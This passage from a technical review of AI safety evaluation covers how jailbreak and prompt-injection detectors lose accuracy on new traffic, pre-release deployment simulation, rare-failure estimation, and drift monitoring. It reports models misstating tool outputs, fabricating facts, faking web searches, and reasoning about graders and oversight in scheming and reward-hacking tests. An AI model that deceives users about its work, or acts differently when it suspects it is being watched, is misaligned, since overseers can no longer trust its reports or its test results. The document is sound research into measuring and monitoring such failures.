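False alarms on unseen benign datasets were just as uneven. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 2.0% of OpenOrca instructions, 7.6% of a set of diverse prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails. Each figure comes from a slightly different probe, trained without the dataset it was tested on. Dolly had the lowest rate of the five benign datasets here as well, which makes it a risky choice for calibrating a detector that will run on other text.

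The detector that works best on one set of prompts may not be the best choice for another. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on three others. Fine-tuned transformer models did best overall, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies was competitive on a set whose harmless prompts contain attack-like wording.

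The accuracy of guard models shows a similar drop. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets and 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful.

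### Displaced thresholds and failed rankings

A threshold that gives too many false alarms on new data may be in the wrong place. In that case, the detector still scores harmful prompts above benign ones, but all the scores have shifted, and the developer can adjust the threshold to match. If the detector no longer scores harmful prompts above benign ones, no threshold can separate them.

Let *R*(α) be the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches when the threshold gives an FPR of exactly α. On the benchmark the developer measures *R*_bench(α), and resetting the threshold on real traffic gives *R*_real(α). The difference

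$$R_{\text{bench}}(\alpha) - R_{\text{real}}(\alpha)$$

is the detection that no threshold can recover at that FPR. For MTK on Llama-2 it is about 40 points (96.5% minus 57.0%). The attacks were the same in both measurements, so the loss comes entirely from the benign side. More of the real users' prompts score as high as the attacks do.

Recalibration returned MTK's FPR to the target, and its ranking was still good enough to catch more than half of the attacks, though it missed the rest. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 did much worse. Its AUROC for SAA was 0.09, so a randomly chosen SAA prompt usually scored below a benign one, and no threshold could separate them usefully.

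Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, using requests whose safety depends on a picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food, but not if the food is spoiled. They trained linear probes on one benchmark (VSCBench or MSSBench) and tested them on the other. Doing this in both directions, at four layers in each of two models that accept images, gave 16 cases.

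When probe thresholds were set for a 5% FPR on one benchmark and applied to another, the FPR depended heavily on where they were set. Thresholds set on VSCBench gave an FPR of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, while those set on MSSBench gave 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench.

The researchers then reset each threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores on the new benchmark. The FPR was between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. This result is partly automatic, because they measured the FPR on the same examples they used to set the threshold.

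Detection stayed very low, at 6.4% to 14.4% averaged over the four layers. A detector that assigned scores at random would catch 5% at the same FPR. Using the test labels to choose the thresholds raised the range only slightly, to 6.9%–14.8%. The transferred probes had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, so they had nearly or entirely lost the ability to rank hazards above non-hazards.

Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The top of that range is too high because many test examples shared a photograph with the training set. When Zhang and colleagues ensured that the training and test sets shared no photographs, probes trained and tested on the same benchmark caught 29.9% to 41.3%, still at least twice the transferred probes' rate. These same-benchmark probes had a realized FPR of 2.2% to 6.7%, so a threshold set for a 5% FPR worked reasonably well on new photographs from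 a source the probes had been trained on.

The transfer probably failed because the probes had learned something specific to each benchmark. In both benchmarks, a probe given only the image, without the request, still predicted the label well. A rule about which images tend to be unsafe in one collection may not hold in another. The same may be true of Fomin's probes, whose AUROC on individual unseen datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Seven standard training remedies failed to close that gap.

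Fomin's overall AUROC of 0.912 probably reflects both problems. It pools scores from many separately trained probes, so it partly compares one probe's scores on benign prompts from one dataset with another probe's scores on attacks from a different dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

The two problems need different data to diagnose. A sample of benign traffic is enough to measure and correct the FPR. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a developer with only that sample would have seen the FPR return to 5% and concluded that the repair had worked. To discover that the detector missed more than 85% of the unsafe requests, the developer would also have needed labeled unsafe examples from the new source, which are much harder to collect from real traffic.

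### Refusal rates in live products

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring refusals on their own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's classifiers for blocking jailbreaks, reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai.

That increase corresponds to 19 conversations. Another sample of the same size could plausibly have given an increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 points by chance. Some of the 19 may also have been harmful, so the increase is not exactly a false positive rate.

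For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using refusal rates from the first week after deployment. They describe the final production system's rate as acceptable. That system was also the hardest to break and took the least compute to run. A week of live traffic is a much larger sample than 5,000 conversations, but it covers only one week. If the four systems went live at different times, changes in what users asked could explain part of any difference in their refusal rates.

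These results show that a deployed safeguard can have a low refusal rate on real traffic, but they are weaker evidence that benchmark thresholds transfer. A developer who sees too many refusals in a trial can raise the threshold before release, so the released product's rate partly reflects what the developer was willing to accept. The 0.38-point figure also covers only the chat product. A coding agent on the same model would send the classifiers very different text and could have a different refusal rate.

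### How much of the gap comes from the mix?

The comparisons between datasets change both the mix of prompt categories and the prompts within each category. ToxicChat covers different topics from Dolly, and its users also write differently about the same topics. The rise from 5% to 23.6% for MTK on Llama-2 could come from either difference or both, so a developer can't tell from its size whether reweighting the Dolly prompts would fix it.

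In one check, Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the mix of prompts. They removed the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers and kept the other prompts, the detectors and the thresholds the same. The FPR barely changed, which rules out that small category as the cause, but the check did not test ordinary topics such as coding or role play.

Researchers can calculate the effect of a change in mix from error rates measured at a fixed threshold. In the *Confidently Wrong* experiment from the previous section, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1.3% of ordinary prompts and 39.7% of emails and tables. If one benign item in ten were an email or table, its FPR would be 5.1%, and if three in ten were, it would be 12.8%. Fomin found a similar contrast in a language-model judge with fixed instructions, which flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA. A change in mix alone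 can therefore produce errors as large as those in the transfer studies if the traffic contains enough content that is often wrongly flagged.

There is also good evidence that prompts within a category differ a great deal. Fomin's probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% in HarmBench. Among indirect prompt injections, accuracy was 98.9% on one dataset and 63% on another. Results varied more within attack categories than between them. A developer who knew exactly how common each category was, but had examples from only one dataset per category, could still choose a threshold that is far off.

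The mixture formula can also be used to test whether the mix of categories could explain a particular gap. Reweighting alone could take MTK from 5% on Dolly to 23.6% only if MTK flags at least 23.6% of benign prompts in at least one Dolly category. If the highest rate in any category were 15%, differences within categories would have to account for at least 8.6 points of the gap.

To measure the split, a researcher would label both sets of prompts with the same categories, keep the detector and threshold fixed, and reweight the Dolly prompts to match ToxicChat's category shares. If the reweighted FPR were 12%, the mix of categories would account for 7 of the 18.6 points between the target and the realized rate, and differences between prompts within the categories would account for the other 11.6. The 200 Dolly prompts in the calibration set would be far too few for this, because only ten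 of them score above the threshold, and the researcher would have to estimate a separate rate for every category from those ten.

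## Can benchmark results predict how often a model will misbehave in use?

A benchmark made up of prompts chosen for their difficulty can't reliably predict how often a model will misbehave in use. Developers can make more accurate forecasts by replaying real conversations with the new model, but these forecasts can still be far off when the test setup differs from the live product.

### Failure rates on difficult prompts

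OpenAI tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results with how often the same kinds of misbehavior occurred in ChatGPT traffic. The table shows some of their figures for GPT-5.4.

| Type of unsafe reply | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate in production | Ratio |
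|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

No single conversion factor turns one column of rates into the other. Of these four types, sexual content was the most common in production, but harassment and violence both had higher rates on the test. The test also doesn't measure failures on prompts that nobody has collected. GPT-5.4 responded safely to every difficult test prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still gave about 11 unsafe replies of that type per 100,000 in production.

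When one model replaces another, the rate of unsafe replies can move in opposite directions on a benchmark and in production. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the benchmark's difficult prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in production.

### Pass marks relative to a reference model

AILuminate sets an absolute limit for its top grade. Its other grades depend on the ratio of a model's failure rate to that of the reference model described earlier. A ratio below 0.5 earns "Very Good", from 0.5 up to 1.5 earns "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues set the reference rate to the worse score of the two small open-weight models behind the reference model, so at least two such models always earn "Good" or better.

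Dividing by a reference cancels anything that multiplies both failure rates by the same factor, but it doesn't cancel the prompt mix. Let *w_k* be the share of prompts about hazard *k*, and let *S_k* and *R_k* be the failure rates of the tested model and the reference on those prompts. The overall ratio is

$$S^* = \frac{\sum_k w_k S_k}{\sum_k w_k R_k} = \sum_k v_k\,\frac{S_k}{R_k}, \qquad v_k = \frac{w_k R_k}{\sum_j w_j R_j}$$

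This is an average of the ratios for the separate hazards, weighted by each hazard's share of the reference's failures. The mix therefore matters unless the tested model has the same ratio for every hazard. In this invented example, the same model earns four different grades, depending on the mix:

| | Weapons only | Sexual content only | Half and half | 90% sexual content | 90% weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
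| Reference failures | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Tested model's failures | 3% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.74% | 2.86% |
| Ratio | 3 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Grade | Poor | Very Good | Good | Very Good | Fair |

AILuminate's equal weights correspond to the "half and half" column, and only its separate grades for each hazard would reveal the weakness on weapons.

Failure rates differ a great deal between hazards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grade bands with one fixed reference system. In its baseline test, without attacks, eight open-weight models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% of prompts about sexual content. The overall rate was 11.08% with equal weights, but a different mix of the same prompts could put it anywhere between those two extremes. The rates for single hazards are imprecise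 because each is based on only 192 responses (24 prompts given to eight models), and just three of the responses about violent crimes were unsafe.

Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that a relative grade also reduces the effect of grader errors by having the grader judge the reference too. False alarms add to both failure rates and so pull the ratio toward 1. Suppose the true failure rates are 1% for the tested model and 3% for the reference, a ratio of 0.33. If the grader also marks 2% of good responses as failures, the measured rates are about 3% and 4.9%. The ratio becomes 0.6, and the grade drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

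Buyers can't tell from a relative grade how often users will see a failure. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four earned "Very Good", eight earned "Good", and none earned "Excellent". According to the page, a good grade means only that risk is low compared with the reference, within the scope of the test. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a model with an unchanged failure rate could earn a lower grade later.

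### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast production rates directly by replaying real conversations with a model before its release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement in June, describes the method as an addition to its targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It has five steps:

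1. Sample user messages at random from the recent traffic of a model already in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehavior, fix the instructions for a model grader. The share of simulated replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
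5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content and unsafe handling of sensitive conversations, and the other nine covered behavior such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic because the researchers left out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

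Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison tests only whether the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. If a grader misses half of all misbehavior in both settings, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both half the true rates.

#### Direction of change

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

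Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the difficult prompts did predict a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

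#### Size of the rates

The forecasts of the rates themselves were less successful. The researchers compared them with a simple baseline, which assumes that each rate will be the same as for the previous model. The table shows selected results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
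| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the output of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been off by only about a factor of three.

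For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the number of incidents *K* that they later counted in *N* replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

The score is high when the forecast makes the actual count improbable. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the baseline's (*p* = 0.66). Common behaviors influence this average most. The simulation's large loss on fabricated facts almost exactly offset its large gain on lying about tools.

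The baseline is hard to beat because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The simulation would therefore be most useful when a new model differs a lot from the last one.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the production results, so the new forecasts were not strictly made in advance. They later corrected an error in one of the baseline's rates, which made the comparison less favorable to their own method.

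### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change between the sampling period and the release, or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own traffic. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and *r*(5.4) for its rate in production. Then

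$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the full forecast error. In the first factor on the right, only the prefixes differ, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. In the second factor, both rates are for GPT-5.4's own conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel and make a forecast right by luck, for example if changed conversations halve it and a flawed environment doubles it.

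The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5, compared with 21 in the actual forecasts. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another difficulty because a search or a file operation may not return what it would have returned in the original conversation.

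This is good evidence that a change in the mix of prompts isn't always the main reason a forecast fails. A developer who responded to the 21-fold miss by reweighting the old conversations would have corrected the smaller problem. The factor of 2.5 also reflects more than the change in mix, because new prefixes can differ from old ones within each topic. Many prefixes also contain earlier replies written by a different model.

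However, the two sets of conversations came from the same product only a few months apart, with the same exclusions. The gap between invented attacks and real traffic is much wider. A factor of 2.5 can also matter a lot, since it would turn a failure rate of 0.1% into 0.25%.

Traffic also changes while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the weekly misbehavior rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the product's instructions during the same weeks may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation, but they now think using only the latest traffic might have worked better.

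#### Simulating tools for coding agents

The environment matters even more for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A developer can't test an unreleased model on live systems, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Working from about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services.

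To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, they showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. This shows that the sessions produced with all of the help look real to one judge, but it doesn't yet show that forecasts for coding agents are accurate.

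### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public log from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The resulting rates differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat rates correctly showed which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, a little better than chance.

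An error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that are two or three years old and come from users of a free third-party service. It suggests that ordinary conversations, even outdated ones, can give an outside auditor a rough idea of production rates. The result covers only chat with OpenAI's models, which WildChat's users were also talking to, so this approach may work less well for other companies.

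Neither source is precise enough for a strict pass mark. If a developer allows at most 100 incidents per 100,000 replies and the simulation forecasts 60, the real rate could be 105 if the forecast is off by the average error.

### When the model can recognize a test

Models may behave differently if they can tell that someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics exams and attempts to catch a model scheming. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of these as tests, compared with 5.4% of production transcripts and 5.1% of simulated production transcripts. According to the researchers, most of the traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a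 request to produce a file called "solution.py". The production transcripts that it mistook for tests mostly involved school assignments or users trying out the model.

Reweighting by category can't remove this difference, because almost all of the test prompts look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations that look like tests and in 1% of all others. If 5% of real conversations look like tests, the true rate is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 0.96%. A benchmark that contains only test-like prompts will show 0.1% however the developer weights its categories, because it has no examples of the other kind to give more weight to.

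It is harder to establish whether real models behave this differently. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of the tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), none of the coding and mathematics tests, and 0.018% of production conversations.

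A broader measure counted any reasoning about graders or oversight. Such reasoning appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests, but in only 0.12% of production conversations. A monitoring model also judged that it affected GPT-5.2's decisions far more in those tests than in production. These are one model's judgments of another's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the cues that suggest a test would be.

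The traditional tests in this comparison also did not include simple chat benchmarks such as AILuminate. A single plain question may be harder to recognize as a test than a long, staged scenario.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

Deployment simulation finds only failures that happen in the sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. ChatGPT had 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would occur about 1,800 times a week.

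*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. It measured that probability on 90 prompts, with 100 responses to each. Gemma, one of the models, failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. The estimate for real use depends almost entirely on how many queries resemble the test prompts. At Gemma's rate, a million queries would produce about 141,000 failures if they all did, but only about 141 if one in a thousand did and the rest caused none.

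#### Extrapolating to the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to predict failures that have not yet occurred in a test. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has some probability of producing the unwanted behavior, even if a single response looks safe. The researchers call this the elicitation probability, *p*. They estimate *p* for every prompt in a test set, convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), and look at how the highest scores are distributed.

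Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions these top scores follow a simple pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, they can estimate the score of the riskiest prompt among 100,000.

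Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on prompts that ask for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that recorded only whether each response was harmful might have found no failures.

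The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. The effect is easy to calculate if all of the riskiest prompts belong to one category and that category's share of traffic grows by a factor of *m*. Prompts above any high score then become *m* times as common, so *n* prompts carry the risk forecast for *m* × *n*. For example, if the category becomes ten times as common, the forecast for 100,000 prompts applies at 10,000.

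#### Rare responses and small changes in wording

Estimating a very small elicitation probability takes many responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which produces harmful responses more often, and sampled from that version instead. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

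$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *x_i* is one of *k* responses, *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the original and unsafe models, and *h* is 1 if a grader considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The weights work like importance weights on prompts, but they correct for a change of model.

The researchers also showed that testing only one response per prompt can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

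Rewording a request could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no jailbreak attempts. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest paraphrase. Both versions ask for the same thing and belong to the same category, so the difference could not be predicted from how common the category is in traffic.

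Estimates from many prompts can still predict the risk on new ones. The researchers split 7,725 paraphrases at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the worst cases easier to predict than they would be for new users' requests.

Other recent methods also reduce the computation needed for sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of the computation to partly written responses that seem to be heading toward the failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates from versions of a model in which the failure is more common, and compares its estimates with direct counts as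 low as 8 failures in 100,000 responses.

More efficient sampling doesn't make the prompts more representative. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that shifts in deployment can make rare failures much more common. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates on those. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the real conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities the previous model lacked, because the old conversations contain no requests that call for those abilities.

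## How can a shift in the prompt mix be detected after deployment?

A developer can detect a shift by comparing live prompts, or the detector's scores on them, with a stored reference sample. These comparisons need no labels, but they can't show whether the detector's FPR or TPR has changed. People have to label a sample of live traffic to measure those rates.

A sample of live traffic from the weeks after release is a more useful reference for detecting a shift than the benchmark prompts. Fomin's classifier could nearly always identify which dataset an example came from, so a test that compares benchmark prompts with live ones will probably report a difference from the first day onward, even if live traffic hasn't changed. The live sample is especially useful if the developer has audited the detector's error rates on it, because a later alarm then means that traffic has moved away from conditions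 in which the threshold worked.

### Category shares and flag rates

The most direct check is to sort live prompts with a topic classifier and compare the shares with those in the reference sample. The chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts *O_k* and the expected counts *E_k*:

$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

In the earlier three-category illustration, the old shares imply 160 general, 30 coding and 10 borderline prompts in a sample of 200. If the developer instead counts 100, 60 and 40, the chi-squared statistic is 142.5. If the mix had not changed, the statistic would exceed 6.0 only about one time in 20. Smaller changes take more data to detect. A rise in borderline prompts from 5% to 7% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the FPR, and the developer needs roughly 1,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

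Category shares don't reveal changes inside a category, such as users pasting in longer texts. They also depend on the topic classifier, which has to put a new topic into one of the old categories or into "other".

The flag rate, the share of all prompts that score above the threshold, is even easier to track. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, the new benign mix in the illustration raises the flag rate from 1.1% to 3.3%. But a wave of attacks that raised prevalence to 2.6% under the old benign mix would have the same effect. About 71% of flags would then be correct, compared with 2.7% under the new benign mix. If a developer mistook the attacks for a new benign topic and raised the threshold until the flag rate was back at 1.1%, most of the attacks would get through.

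### Tests on the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of scores instead of a single cut-off. Let *F*(*s*) be the share of prompts that score at or below *s*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the live and reference versions of this curve:

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{live}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|$$

If 60% of reference prompts but only 45% of live prompts score at or below 0.1, for example, *D* is at least 0.15.

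The KS test detects broad changes in scores well but is weak in the upper tail, where developers place thresholds. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.25% changes the cumulative score distribution at the threshold by only 2.25 percentage points. Even with a very large reference sample, a gap of that size is statistically significant only with about 3,600 or more live prompts. Counting flagged prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the same rise with about 230 live prompts. The KS test may need fewer than 3,600 if a new topic also changes the scores below the threshold.

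Like the flag rate, the KS test can't distinguish an increase in harmful traffic from a new benign topic, since both can raise scores. It also misses attacks that the detector scores like ordinary prompts.

### Tests on the content

Other tests compare the prompts themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether prompts resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble prompts from the other sample. With *k* for the similarity of two embeddings, *x* and *x*′ for reference prompts and *y* and *y*′ for live ones, it is

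$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\,k(x,x') + \text{avg}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\text{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test can reveal a new topic whose prompts get the same scores as the old ones. Such a topic doesn't change the false positive rate, so an MMD alarm may not require any action.

Another option is a domain classifier. The developer trains it on half of the reference and live prompts to predict which sample a prompt came from, then tests it on the other half. If both samples are the same size and have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. Unlike the MMD, it can also rank the live prompts by how much they differ from the reference prompts, so the developer can see which ones to read.

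*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on small images of digits and everyday objects. The best method overall was to run a KS test on each output probability of an image classifier. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but caught up as the sample grew.

In experiments on images, changes in the mix of classes were among the hardest shifts to detect. When some or all images of one class were removed, the best method detected the change in 40% of trials with 1,000 images and in 70% with 10,000. Some of these trials removed only a tenth of one of the ten classes, which barely changes the mix. The results show how the tests compare with each other, but they don't predict detection rates on prompts.

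A statistically significant difference can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes slant differently. On a product with millions of prompts a day, a sensitive test will constantly find differences of this kind. To check whether a difference is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. This can find a problem with little labeling, but these examples are the most unusual ones in the new data, so their error rate doesn't estimate the overall rate.

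Novelty is also a poor indicator of harm when a system judges single conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a guard model with a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal activations lie from those of known safe conversations. They set the threshold for a 1% FPR on familiar safe conversations, then tested the combination on similar safe conversations translated into Swahili. It flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the novelty detector's reference data cut the combination's rate to 7.6%.

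The combination caught more of the unfamiliar misbehavior it was meant for, 44.8% on average compared with 38.8% for the guard alone, but it caught only 1.8% of insecure code. A high novelty score is therefore a better reason to send a conversation to a reviewer than to block it.

### Slow drift

A test that looks only at the latest day or the latest 100 prompts can miss a small change that persists. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses over time. If *x_t* is the value on day *t*, and μ and σ are its usual mean and standard deviation, the running total is

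$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

The allowance *k* is often 0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero under ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

Suppose a fixed daily sample usually contains 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 10, and drift raises the average to 110. A rule that raises an alarm when there are more than 130 flags in one day would take about 40 days on average to detect the drift. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 5 would take about 10 days. Without drift, each would raise a false alarm only once every two or three years.

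A chart of flags still can't show what caused the rise. It also relies on days being independent and having the same average, but personal use of Claude.ai rises every weekend. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

### A test on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Each simulated stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in mixed languages, long multi-turn texts, real jailbreaks, or prompts with computer-generated attack suffixes. The monitor compared the latest scores with the first scores in the stream, using windows of 100 or 200 scores. Twenty random repetitions of each combination of classifier, shift and window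 size gave 800 runs.

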